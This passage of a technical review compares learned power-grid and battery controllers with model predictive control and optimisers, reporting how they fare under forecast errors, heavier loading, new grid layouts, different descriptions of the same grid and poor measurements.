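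The choice of optimiser made a far larger difference. The two versions of MPC differed by more than $700 during the collapse because one had no information about a cost that the scoring included. If Chen and colleagues had used only that version as their baseline, the learned policy would have appeared to beat MPC easily.

They also replaced the forecasts without retraining the policy, this time testing on weeks that did not overlap. The policy earned about $18 a week with each of three forecasts based on daily or weekly patterns, but only $8.91, about half as much, with a cruder persistence forecast. MPC's profit fell by about a quarter, from $22.74 to $16.71. The policy was also slower, taking 2.5 milliseconds per decision compared with 1.5 for MPC.

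In a third comparison, the learned policy came closer to MPC. Valiyev (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems*, simulated a plant that makes hydrogen from solar and grid electricity, with a battery and a storage tank. MPC and one of two PPO policies received noisy forecasts of sunshine, prices and demand, with larger errors further ahead. MPC earned the most. According to the results section, the profit of the policy with forecasts "approaches the MPC benchmark", mainly through better timing. However, Valiyev writes in the abstract and conclusion that this policy did not consistently outperform the one without forecasts, and the text does not quantify the gap.

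The simulation covered a single synthetic week. Each hour had a 2% chance of a price spike, so a week contains about three on average, and a controller's profit could depend on how it happened to handle them. The study is reasonable evidence that a learned policy can run such a plant competently, but weak evidence about how close such policies come to MPC in general.

### What kept the New York policy within its limits

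Besides the advice, Chen and colleagues use two layers to enforce physical limits on their policy. The limits concern the battery's charge, its reduced power as it ages, and how much its output may change from hour to hour. An action mask sets the probability of infeasible actions to zero before the policy chooses. If an infeasible request still gets through, a projection step replaces it with a feasible one.

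The researchers switched these layers off in different combinations, using the same five trained policies. They list seven variants, but two have the same layers active and the same results, so only six are distinct. The last two columns show averages per trained policy during the price collapse.

| Active layers | Profit before the collapse | Profit during the collapse | Infeasible requests | Ramp violations |
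|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, projection and advice | $30.59 | $18.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask and projection | $30.59 | $16.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask and advice | $30.59 | $18.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection and advice | $29.58 | $17.28 | 2,258.6 | 0 |
| Advice only | $27.46 | $14.31 | 2,257.4 | 23.4 |
| None | $27.41 | $13.00 | 2,410.6 | 23.2 |

Without the mask, the policy chose an infeasible action in about a third of its 6,720 decisions, presumably because it had trained with the mask in place and so had not learned the limits. Projection corrected all of these actions at a cost of about a dollar per window. With both the mask and projection off, the battery changed its output too fast about 23 times.

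The full system's clean record is therefore due to the mask and would be poor evidence for trusting the network alone. The mask did not reduce profit in these tests, and profit was lowest with every layer removed.

The advice had much less effect, changing 185 of 33,600 decisions during the collapse, each time from a trade to doing nothing. It improved the next hour's result when the battery was nearly empty but worsened it when the battery was about half full, so the small gain in average profit does not come from consistently better decisions.

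### When forecast errors hurt the optimiser

*Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series* (2026), a paper on battery management, states the common view that optimisation can be perfect with perfect information but is highly sensitive to forecast error. The Portuguese and New York results offer little support for this view, while two other studies offer more.

The older study, *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (Zhang, Eseye and colleagues, 2022), simulated a 13-bus local network that an extreme event had cut off from the main grid. Over six hours, in five-minute steps, a controller had to restore power to 15 loads of different priority, using solar panels, a wind turbine, a battery and a small gas turbine with limited fuel. The researchers added artificial errors to the wind and solar forecasts, which grew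 to an average of between 0 and 25% of capacity by the end of the six hours.

With perfect forecasts, model predictive control (MPC) scored 27.6 and the learned policies scored between 25.2 and 26.9, or 91.2% to 97.3% of the MPC score. MPC still scored higher at 5% forecast error. At higher error levels, the learned policies did better on average over 504 test scenarios per level.

The scoring helps explain the reversal. The penalty for dropping a restored load was 100 times the reward for supplying it for one step, and the simulation lasted only 72 steps, so restoring a load and dropping it later always lost more than it gained. MPC treated its forecast as certain, so it restored some loads that it had to drop when there was less wind or sun than forecast. Planning for the mean forecast failed in the same way in the earlier example with uncertain demand.

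Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each error level, so each could learn how much to rely on its forecasts. Policies given one or two hours of forecasts did worse than those given four or six hours when errors were small, but better when errors were large. The New York policy was not trained on persistence forecasts, and its performance fell more than MPC's when it had to use them. A learned controller's robustness to forecast errors seems to depend on whether its training included errors of the same kind.

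One of the two MPC baselines held some generation in reserve, but the amount was fixed. Neither planned over several possible futures. Both also used a linear approximation of power flow, while the learned policies trained in the same full simulator that produced the scores. Forecast errors cannot account for all of the difference between MPC and the policies. Even with perfect forecasts, voltages stayed outside their limits more than twenty times as long under MPC as under the policies, in the scenarios where violations occurred. The violations were small, with an average voltage of 0.947 against a limit of 0.95.

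Three standard algorithms produced much worse results when applied directly, so the researchers first trained the policies on a simpler problem with perfect forecasts and then continued on the real one. The two stages took about 230 million steps, 460 times as many as in the Portuguese study. The tasks are different, but the gap suggests that the Portuguese policy was undertrained.

The more recent study, *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated a home in Wellington, New Zealand, with solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and an electric car. The controllers had to keep the indoor temperature between 20 and 24 °C from 17:00 to 09:00, and within a wider range during the day. The car had to be at least 80% charged when it left. The study trained the learned controllers on 2023 data and tested all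 controllers on 2024 data with the same imperfect forecasts. The temperature forecasts were typically off by about 1.3 °C.

| Controller | Annual cost (NZD) | Hours outside comfort range | Average discomfort (°C-hours per day) | Days the car missed its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed learned controller with guard | 3,266 | 103 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Rule-based | 3,575 | 329 | 0.394 | 0 |
| MPC | 2,683 | 1,443 | 0.605 | 4 |
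| PPO with projection | 3,062 | 726 | 1.332 | 0 |
| Plain PPO | 3,260 | 3,325 | 6.444 | 72.8 |

As the forecasts went from perfect to degraded, MPC's comfort violations rose from 103 to 1,443 hours a year, while its cost changed by at most NZD 10. The proposed controller's violations stayed at about 103 hours. MPC was still the cheapest, and the proposed controller cost 22% more.

The number of hours outside the comfort range makes MPC look worse than it was. Dividing total discomfort by those hours gives an average deviation of about 0.15 °C for MPC, compared with about 0.5 °C for the proposed controller, which spent far fewer hours outside the range. MPC also met the researchers' statistical limit on comfort, exceeding the weekly discomfort budget in 3.8% of weeks when up to 10% was allowed. The researchers classify it as infeasible because the car missed its charge target on four days,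 by an average of roughly one percentage point.

MPC planned up to the edge of the comfort range, so a small error was enough to push the temperature outside it. Keeping the simulated house a tenth of a degree warmer takes about 5 watts of continuous electric power. A margin of a few tenths of a degree would probably have prevented most of the violations for little extra power, but Yuan and colleagues did not test one.

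The proposed controller had a guard that used the measured temperature and a simple model of the house to correct the heat pump's setting before each step. A similar rule made sure the car could still reach its target. When the researchers removed the guard, comfort violations rose to 877 hours even with perfect forecasts, and the car missed its target on 122 days. Plain PPO, also a learned policy, spent even more hours outside the comfort range. Most of the robustness therefore came from the guard, which could in principle be added to MPC as well. The study did not test MPC with the guard, so it cannot separate the benefit of learning from that of checking each action against a measurement.

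### Conditions for a fair comparison

The five studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Forecasts for the learned policy | Optimiser's treatment of uncertainty | Limits on the learned policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese battery | None | Yesterday's profile, taken as certain | Clipping to physical limits | MPC far ahead |
| New York battery | Same as MPC | Point forecast | Mask and projection | MPC slightly ahead |
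| Hydrogen plant | Same kind as MPC, for one of two policies | Point forecast | Feasibility layer | MPC ahead by an unstated amount |
| Load restoration | Same as MPC, with training at each error level | Point forecast, with or without a fixed reserve | Corrections, and a penalty on voltage | MPC ahead up to 5% error, then learning |
| New Zealand home | Same as MPC | Point forecast without a margin | Guard using measurements | MPC cheaper, learning better within limits |

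The consequences of a forecast error matter as well as the quality of the forecast. In Portugal, a poor demand forecast might waste a few cents. At the hydrogen plant, unmet demand cost only the lost sale. In load restoration, dropping one load could cancel hours of reward, which favours a cautious controller.

All five studies used MPC that planned for a single predicted future. None included stochastic optimisation, which ranks higher among the benchmarks described earlier. The load restoration study therefore shows that a controller that has learned to allow for forecast error can beat an optimiser that makes little or no such allowance, but it leaves open whether the controller would beat one that plans for uncertainty. The weakness of planning for a single future is well known. *Battery-Swapping Station Operation Under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues on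 stationary batteries, in which planning on mean forecasts could lead to constraint violations. Fixed reserves made the controller more robust but left part of the battery unused.

A learned policy picks up from its training data how wrong the forecasts tend to be, so giving an optimiser the same forecast does not give it equal information. The optimiser also needs a set of scenarios or a safety margin estimated from the same history. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* has a useful design for measuring the value of each piece of information. It compares the results of MPC on the average forecast, MPC on 100 scenarios, and versions that have no weather forecast or receive measurements late.

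The controllers should also have the same objective and be subject to the same checks. The New York MPC that left out wear fails the first condition, and the New Zealand MPC without a guard fails the second. A convincing comparison also needs several training runs, a test period not used in training, and a benchmark that covers the whole test period. It should report both the size and frequency of violations. None of the five studies meets all of these conditions. Together they suggest that plain MPC is hard to beat when forecast errors have minor consequences, but that it needs a margin or a guard when the consequences are larger.

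### Grids where nobody can compute the optimum

The perfect-foresight benchmark may be infeasible to compute for larger transmission problems, such as those in RL2Grid, the set of simulated environments introduced earlier. Marchesini and colleagues developed RL2Grid with RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO. Most of its tasks concern topology, meaning which lines, generators and loads connect to one another inside each substation. Changing these connections redirects power and can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost, whereas changing generator output usually costs money.

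The difficulty is the number of possible layouts. In RL2Grid each substation has two busbars, the conductors to which everything else connects. With $n$ lines, $g$ generators and $l$ loads, the number of ways to rearrange a substation is

$$
2^{\,n+g+l-1} - 2^{\,g+l} - 1
$$

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible layouts, and some substations on the larger grids have more than 65,000. The number of combinations multiplies across substations and successive steps. Marchesini and colleagues note that no tractable method finds the best topology at scale, and that human operators choose layouts based on past practice.

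The main measure is therefore the survival rate, the share of a simulated month that passes before the grid collapses. The grid collapses when generation no longer meets demand or part of the grid becomes disconnected. Rules based on operators' practice partly replace the missing optimum as a benchmark. One rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Another also uses these periods to return substations to their original layout, one at a time. Marchesini and colleagues combined both rules with learned policies, which then acted only when a line came close to its limit.

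| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 buses, with maintenance and sudden line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, with maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 buses, with maintenance, sudden line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These figures are for the easiest version of each task, with only 50 possible actions. A rate of 0.29 means the grid lasted about eight days. In the tasks closest to ordinary dispatch, where the policy adjusts generators and batteries, no algorithm exceeded 0.25 on any of the four grids, though these runs did not use the rules. The researchers limited training to 48 hours, so longer runs might do better. Policies trained with explicit constraints performed poorly even on the 14-bus grid and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones.

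RL2Grid grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions held between 2019 and 2023 on the same simulation software. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' review of the 2020 contest, reports that four of the top five teams on each of its two tracks used reinforcement learning. But a simple expert system that simulated 200 selected actions and chose among them came second on one track. The learned agents also simulated their best candidate actions before acting. Their success is therefore evidence for learning combined with a check by simulation, but little evidence of how a neural network would perform if its output went straight to the grid.

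Rule-based experts vary a great deal as benchmarks, so, as with MPC, whether a learned controller beats "the expert" depends on which expert the researchers chose. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), two rule-based experts performed well on a 5-bus grid under simulated attacks. In one scenario in *PowRL* (2022), only a hand-written expert heuristic survived. But in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), which tested agents on 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds, a basic expert agent scored below the more advanced agents.

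In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), the best agent kept the 14-bus grid running for 98.4% of a four-week period on average, compared with 91.8% for the best PPO agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. It used tree search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, simulating many sequences of actions before choosing one. These figures are averages of the best results reached during training, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. A version of the search without any learned guidance survived almost as long as a guided one, at 7,220 steps compared with 7,250. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and physical rules may contribute more than the learned policy does.

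Survival is also a coarse measure that leaves out cost, so the competitions scored operating costs and blackout losses as well. RL2Grid disconnects a line only after it has been overloaded for more than two steps, so a policy can survive while breaking line limits for up to ten minutes at a time. Some scenarios may be impossible to survive, so it is unclear how far a survival rate of 0.29 falls below the best achievable rate. The simulated failures are random, so surviving them does not establish N-1 security. Marchesini and colleagues list exhaustive testing of single failures among the improvements that future environments need.

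## Tests of trained models on unfamiliar operating states

Most comparisons in the previous section tested a policy under conditions much like those it was trained on. A stress test keeps the trained model fixed and changes the operating conditions. Researchers have made loads more variable, run the grid close to its limits, switched lines, moved the model to a different grid and given the model worse measurements. The loss of performance ranges from almost none to complete failure.

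### ML-OPF-Bench on familiar data

ML-OPF-Bench, the source of the earlier example of training by imitation, is the broadest of these tests. It covers 11 methods for DC-OPF and 12 for AC-OPF on standard grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses. For each grid, Liu and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 load cases and tested them on 1,000 more from the same distribution, in which each load varies around its usual value with a relative standard deviation of 12%.

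Three of the methods learn only from solved examples. They are linear regression, a plain neural network and a graph neural network, which passes information between connected buses. Six others add physics to the training through penalties for broken limits, the equations that any optimal solution must satisfy, or a reward. The remaining methods are hybrids that run a further calculation on the model's output. One, projection, replaces a DC dispatch with the nearest one that satisfies every limit. Another, feasibility recovery, runs an AC-OPF solver whenever a prediction fails a check.

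The benchmark measures prediction error, violations, the cost gap and the time per decision. Prediction error is the average error in generator output, excluding the slack generator, as a percentage of average output. For violations, the researchers take the largest one of each type in every test case and average over the cases.

The plain network did well on familiar data, with a prediction error of 0.306% on the 118-bus AC grid and 4.0% on the 300-bus one. It took less than 20 milliseconds per decision. Linear regression was close behind, with errors of 0.518% and 4.6%. On each of the three grids, no other method did at least as well as linear regression on all four scores and better on at least one.

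Cost alone was a poor measure of performance even on the 300-bus DC grid, where linear regression had an average cost gap of −0.003% but still broke network limits. Cost is summed across generators, so too much power from one can offset too little from another even when the resulting line flows are wrong.

Feasibility recovery almost exactly reproduced the reference solutions on the two smaller AC grids. This is weak evidence about learning because every test case failed the check, so the method ran a conventional solver every time. On the 300-bus grid, it took about 1.6 seconds per decision, and the solver failed in 108 of the 1,000 cases.

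### Wider load variation

The first stress test raised the standard deviation of each load on the 118-bus grid from 12% to 25% and left the limits unchanged. Errors, violations and cost gaps grew by a median factor of about three in DC-OPF and two in AC-OPF. The plain network's prediction error doubled in DC-OPF and rose fivefold in AC-OPF, reaching 1.5% in both.

One hybrid did much worse, with its DC prediction error rising from 0.7% to 17.2%. It predicts which limits will be binding in each case, choosing among the combinations in its training data, and then solves for the dispatch. The error probably rose because wider variation produces combinations that the training data did not contain.

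The shift is smaller than it sounds. If *n* loads of equal size vary independently, each with relative standard deviation σ, most of the variation cancels in the total:

$$
\frac{\text{standard deviation of total demand}}{\text{total demand}} \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}
$$

The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they are equal in size and vary independently, a standard deviation of 12% per load makes total demand vary by only 1.2%, and 25% per load makes it vary by 2.5%. Unequal loads would raise both figures somewhat. Real loads across a region rise and fall together, and total demand can easily change by tens of percent within a day. The test therefore mostly shifted demand between buses.

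*Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (Nguyen, Deka and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar shift in graded steps to local distribution networks, in which the three phases of the alternating current carry unequal loads. A neural network sets the output of solar units, a projection enforces the units' own limits, and a power-flow calculation then finds the resulting voltages. The objective is the cost plus a penalty for each exceeded network limit, so the method's gap to a conventional optimiser reflects both cost and penalties.

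The shift in operating states was created by randomly raising or lowering every load and every solar unit's available power by at least a set percentage.

| Smallest change to each input | 123-bus gap | 240-bus gap | 906-bus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.32% | 0.92% | 0.56% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.76% | 0.64% |
| 15% | 5.65% | 0.56% | 8.27% |
| 20% | 9.50% | 0.49% | 15.80% |

A 5% shift did no measurable harm. At 20%, the median gap was still only 0.21% on the 123-bus network and 0.06% on the 906-bus network, but a minority of cases made the averages high. On the 906-bus network, 87% of cases stayed within 1% of the optimiser, so the other 13% must have averaged a gap of more than 100%. Nearly all of that gap came from voltage penalties. The economic cost stayed within about 0.2% of the optimiser's, so the problem would not be visible from the median or the cost alone.

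On the 240-bus network, the relative gap fell because the optimiser's objective roughly doubled as the shift grew, while the absolute difference between the optimiser and the trained model stayed about the same. The optimiser's objective rose because its solutions also exceeded more voltage limits. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the model improved.

Nguyen and colleagues trained on a wide range of conditions, with loads from 20% to 150% of their base values and solar output from zero to full. This probably explains much of the robustness to small shifts. They also report gaps of at most 1.04% in two stressed situations, high load with little sun and low load with plenty of sun. But these situations made up 40% of the training data, so the results show that a model can learn stressed states but don't test how it would handle new ones.

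### Heavy loading and new limits

The second stress test in ML-OPF-Bench was far harsher. It used a published variant of the 118-bus grid with much heavier loading and different operating limits. The table shows the results for some of the methods. Line overload is the worst overload in each case, averaged over the cases. An overload of 100% means twice the limit.

| Method | Error, familiar loads | Error, wider variation | Error, heavy loading | Line overload, heavy loading | Cost gap, heavy loading |
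|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC: linear regression | 1.013% | 2.073% | 79.277% | 146% | −28.9% |
| DC: plain network | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% | 146% | −29.2% |
| DC: network with penalties | 0.364% | 0.791% | 66.399% | 212% | −30.3% |
| DC: network with penalties and projection | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% | 0% | +3.8% |
| AC: plain network | 0.306% | 1.549% | 87.063% | 124% | −25.5% |
| AC: feasibility recovery | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% | 0.0% |

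The plain network had ranked first among the AC methods on familiar data, but its output was useless under heavy loading. In DC-OPF, its dispatches left the slack generator outside its operating range by an average of 18 per unit, or 1,800 MW at the usual base of 100 MVA. The graph network gave no usable AC result because the power-flow calculation never converged.

The same failure explains the large negative cost gaps. The DC-OPF reference is the cheapest dispatch that respects the limits, so a dispatch that costs 29% less must break at least one of them. The calculated costs were for outputs that the generators could not produce and flows that the lines could not carry.

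The physics-based methods were trained with penalties for these violations, yet in DC-OPF the five that used penalties or optimality equations had slightly larger total violations than the plain network. A penalty changes a model's parameters only during training, and these penalties were based on the old limits and on loads from the old range. Like the demand-only network in the earlier hot-day example, most of the models receive only the loads as input, so they cannot adjust to a new limit.

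Giving a model generator limits as input is not enough if they never change in training. The graph network for DC-OPF received these limits, but they were the same in every training case, so it could not learn how different limits affect the solution. Its error rose to 65.5% when the limits changed.

Only projection and feasibility recovery kept violations low, because both run an optimisation with the new limits at the time of the decision. Liu and colleagues credit this online optimisation for much of the robustness. With these methods, a poor prediction raises the cost of dispatch without overloading a line. The prediction was poor here, and the projected dispatch cost 3.8% more than the optimum. The optimisation also makes each decision slower. Projection took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the plain DC network, and feasibility recovery took 600 milliseconds, compared with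 13 for the plain AC network.

The test changed the loads and the limits together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the models' failures. Because it went straight from normal conditions to an extreme, it also cannot show how far loading could rise before the models began to fail.

### What more data and longer training bought

More training data improved prediction accuracy more than feasibility. On the 118-bus AC grid, Liu and colleagues varied the training set from 1,000 to 35,000 cases. The plain network's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.56}$, where *N* is the number of cases, so four times the data cut it by a little over half. Its reactive-power violations fell only as $N^{-0.15}$, so four times the data would cut them by about a fifth and halving them would take about 90 times the data, although the fit is loose. In DC-OPF, violations of generator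 limits did not fall consistently.

Linear regression hardly improved with more data, but it had the lowest error of all the models with 1,000 cases. That makes it a sensible starting point for a grid with few solved examples.

Training time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data and differed widely between methods. For 10,000 cases on the 118-bus AC grid, the plain network trained in 35 seconds. The network with penalties took almost six hours because its training estimated the effect of each change through repeated power-flow calculations. Its prediction error was also more than three times that of the plain network. Larger networks were not reliably more accurate. One with four layers of 128 neurons had an error of 0.206%, compared with 0.310% for one with four layers of 512.

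All of these scaling results come from familiar test data, so they are no evidence that more cases of the same kind would have prevented the failure under heavy loading.

### New network layouts

When an operator switches a line out, the right response to the same loads can change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) tested how such switching affects power-flow models, which predict the voltages that result from given loads and generator settings. These models don't make dispatch decisions, but a controller could use one to check whether a decision is safe.

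The researchers created 50 layouts of a 14-bus grid by gradually changing which buses the lines connect. They also made the loads higher, lower, more variable, unevenly spread or correlated between buses. They calculated the flows implied by the voltages that each of eight models predicted, and checked these against the true flows. The table gives the share of cases that passed for the best model on each measure.

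| Training | Test | Passed practical check | Passed relaxed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | All 50 layouts, similar loads | 21.8% | 87.0% |
| All 50 layouts | Same 50 layouts, similar loads | 19.3% | 94.9% |
| One layout | Shifted loads | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| One layout | Shifted loads on the 20 most altered layouts | 0.0% | 42.2% |

The zero in the last row applies to all eight models. This result is worse than it looks, because the practical check accepts a prediction even when the power implied at the buses is off by up to twice the typical load. The relaxed check allows an error of up to eight times the typical load.

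Even when training had covered every layout in the test, however, the best of these models passed the practical check in fewer than one case in five. The last row therefore shows a shift making a weak model useless, which is less informative than the failure of an accurate one would be. The third row also mixes two effects. Liu, Stiasny and colleagues present it as a change in loads alone, but they list all 50 layouts in the test data.

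Five of the eight models received only the loads, so they could not detect that a line had moved. The other three also received a description of the network but did no better in the test on new layouts with similar loads. They passed the practical check in 9.6% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 17.4% to 21.8% for the five load-only models. All had trained on a single layout, so the network description never varied during training, as with the generator limits in ML-OPF-Bench.

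Training on varied grid layouts seems to help models handle similar ones. On PFΔ, a benchmark of almost 860,000 solved power-flow cases, models trained on grids with one element out of service did better on grids with two out.

For policies that act over time, the evidence on new layouts is mixed. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to run batteries on distribution networks with 34 and 69 buses, in 15-minute steps over a day. One policy used an ordinary neural network and three used graph neural networks. On the distribution networks used in training, the policies saved 70% to 76% as much as a perfect-foresight optimiser with 34 buses and 53% to 59% as much with 69 buses.

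After the researchers reconfigured the lines, the graph policies handled voltages better than the ordinary policy but had no consistent overall advantage over it. Gao and colleagues also write that graph policies consistently reduce the number of voltage violations, but their figures for the original networks do not support this. On the 69-bus network, the ordinary policy averaged 77 violations. Two of the graph policies averaged 54 and 33, but the third, for which training had failed in one of five runs, averaged 151. On the 34-bus network, all four policies averaged four or five violations.

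### Moving a model to another grid

An ordinary neural network usually can't be used on a grid of a different size, because it has a fixed number of inputs. Gao and colleagues' ordinary policy takes 46 inputs on the 34-bus grid and would need 89 on the 69-bus grid. A graph neural network applies the same calculation at every bus, so it can run on any grid.

Gao and colleagues' graph policies could run on both networks without retraining, but moving them from one to the other markedly reduced performance and increased voltage violations. One likely reason is that the policies receive only a list of which buses connect, without the electrical properties of the lines. Those properties largely determine how much a battery changes the voltage around it, so without them a policy has to rely on relationships that held on its old network.

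Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, looked for training methods that make it easier to apply power-flow models to unfamiliar grids. They trained three graph-based models on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them, without further training, on a 500-bus grid. They measured the average mismatch between the power entering and leaving each bus.

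For two of the models, training directly on that mismatch worked better than imitating a solver's answers. The third already had a physics term in its original training and did not benefit. These results are compatible with ML-OPF-Bench, where physics terms were no protection, because the two tests measure different things. Power has to balance at every bus on every grid, so a model can reuse what it learns about balancing power, whereas the limits on a particular generator or line hold only for that grid.

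Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training was the most effective change. The original data held these properties fixed, so a model could become tuned to a narrow range of values. For one model, the variation cut the mismatch on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% when the model was trained on the 118-bus grid alone, and by 41.6% when it was trained on all three small grids. It made no significant difference to a model that does not take line properties as input.

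Two other methods helped less. Training on all three grids together was about as good as training on the largest one, and removing extra lines and generators at random helped one model but could harm the other two. Sanghi and colleagues suspect that some of the random removals created grids with no valid solution. Training on several small grids never matched training on the 500-bus grid itself. Sanghi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on a small amount of data from the new grid next.

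### The same grid, described differently

A grid can also be unfamiliar to a model even when nothing physical has changed. The same network can be stored with its buses in a different order, with a different bus as the zero point for voltage angles, or with one generator recorded as two smaller ones. A conventional solver should find an equivalent solution in each case. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) tested whether learned models do too.

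They defined 13 such changes and applied them to 17 model configurations. Each configuration gave a different answer after at least six of the changes. Six changes, including the new zero point for angles and the split generator, altered the answer of every configuration. The threshold for a difference was one millionth of a unit. When the researchers made it a thousand times larger, every configuration still gave a different answer after at least four changes.

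Only two of the 17, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA, were trained models. GridSFM-Open was consistent under one of the 13 changes and LUMINA under four. The other 15 had random parameters, so their results can show that a design does not guarantee consistent answers, but not how a trained version would behave.

When Peng and Nair reordered the rows in GridSFM-Open's input, the cost of the dispatch it predicted changed by a median of 23.4% of the optimal cost. Adding a separate, unconnected network changed it by 50.2%. The predictions were infeasible, so these figures measure the model's sensitivity to its input, not money an operator would lose.

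The researchers traced the problem mainly to data preparation. For example, the software summarises the grid's electrical distances using up to 64 reference buses, which it selects partly by their position in the list. It also records the direction of flow on lines that carry almost no power, where rounding errors determine the sign. The researchers also found an indexing bug. An operator could encounter faults like these after a routine update of the network model, even when load and generation are normal.

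Training on reworded versions of the same grid lowered the error on such versions for three of four models. However, most of the largest improvement came from a mismatch between the numerical software used in training and in testing, which had made the original model look worse than it was. All predictions from all four models remained infeasible.

### Worse measurements

A controller can also receive unreliable data about a familiar grid. In one small example, the New York battery policy's profit halved with a cruder forecast.

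In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of information quality from that of policy quality. They trained PPO policies to adjust generators and reconnect lines on a simulated grid with 36 substations, then froze the policies and ran each with three versions of the current loads: an uncorrected forecast, a forecast corrected with noisy measurements, and the true values. The random events on the grid were the same in all three cases, so any difference in a policy's results came from the load information.

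The correction keeps a set of possible load patterns. At each step, it moves them forward with a forecasting model, shifts them towards the latest measurements and passes their average to the policy. The frozen policies earned more reward with this correction than with the raw forecast, and came closer to their results when given the true loads. The advantage grew when Hu and colleagues made the loads more uncertain than in training.

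Some of a policy's apparent failure under a shift may therefore come from bad inputs, which an operator could correct without changing the policy. Better measurements are unlikely to take the same frozen policy much beyond its result with true loads. The experiment favours the filter in one respect, because the filter assumes random, bell-shaped measurement noise, and a meter stuck on an old value would produce a different kind of error. The simulation also uses DC power flow, so it cannot show how bad load data would affect voltages.

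### How well constructed shifts represent real ones

Nearly all of these tests use artificial loads on standard networks. *Learning to Optimally Dispatch Power* (Boero, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare comparison with data from a real grid. The researchers published the structure of Uruguay's 107-bus transmission grid and more than two years of recorded demand and generation. Renewable sources cover about 97% of the country's annual demand, which leaves few choices about active power, so they studied reactive power dispatch, in which the operator sets generator voltages and compensating equipment to reduce losses.

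The same two kinds of neural network were trained once on the recorded data and once on artificial data for the same grid, in which each input was drawn evenly from within 30% of its average.

| Data and method | Voltage error (per unit) | Reactive power error (MVAr) | Cases within all limits | Within limits relaxed by 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, plain network | 0.00046 | 0.28 | 98.1% | not reported |
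| Artificial, graph network | 0.00055 | 0.29 | 98.6% | not reported |
| Recorded, plain network | 0.0026 | 2.75 | 64.8% | 92.6% |
| Recorded, graph network | 0.0037 | 3.76 | 61.4% | 74.6% |
| Recorded, conventional solver | – | – | 79.8% | 100% |

Boero and colleagues summarise the increase in error as tenfold, which is right for reactive power, but the voltage errors rose about six or seven times. On recorded data, the graph network's losses were on average 0.25% below the solver's, but the network broke limits more often.

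The experiment shows that real conditions are harder to learn than artificial ones, but not what happens when a model moves from one to the other, because each model was trained and tested on the same kind of data. Solar output is zero every night, hydropower follows the seasons, and wind is irregular, while the artificial inputs all have the same simple shape. Part of the increase may also come from a modest shift over time, because the researchers split the artificial data at random but tested the models trained on recorded data on a later period than the one used for training.

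The recorded data therefore suggest that artificial tests are too easy in ordinary conditions. It is less clear whether they are also too easy as stress tests. Changing every load randomly and independently, as in the study of distribution networks, can produce patterns that would never occur, and a model may fail on those without being unsafe in practice. The same method rarely reproduces the effects of real events such as a heat wave, which raises demand everywhere while lowering the capacity of lines. The heavy-loading case in ML-OPF-Bench is closer to such an event, but it is a single constructed extreme on one grid.

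The researchers also choose different shifts, grids and measures, so a 10% loss in one study cannot be compared with a 10% loss in another. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), whose *PGLearn* is a collection of datasets and evaluation tools for OPF, argue that the lack of common standards is slowing progress in the field. The grids tested are also far smaller than the largest cases in the US competition, which have 24,000 buses. Peng and Nair included a grid with 4,661 buses, but the other tests of frozen models used transmission grids with at most 500.

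Most of the datasets also leave out the hardest states. Liu and colleagues kept only cases their solver could solve. Liu, Stiasny and colleagues kept their load changes moderate so that the power-flow calculations would converge. In Uruguay, the solver failed on about a quarter of the recorded hours, and the researchers removed them from the data. Some of those failures may have come from errors in the records or a solver that stopped too early. But the grid was operating in all of those hours, and a deployed controller would have had to produce a dispatch for each.

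## Experiments on retraining and adapting a policy

When a policy fails under new conditions, such as heavy loading, an operator can retrain it on data from those conditions. Training can be quick, and the plain network in ML-OPF-Bench took 35 seconds to train on 10,000 cases. But a safe update has several other steps, most of which take longer.

### The steps of an update

The operator first has to notice that conditions have changed. Some changes are known in advance, such as a new line or a lower limit, but others appear only gradually in the data. In the earlier example with uncertain demand, where the chance of high demand fell from 50% to 20%, an operator using a standard 5% significance test would need about 16 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If only observations from different days are independent, collecting them takes more than two weeks. Such a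 shift may not show up in costs, as in that example, so a better check is to solve OPF for a sample of intervals and compare the result with the policy's dispatch.

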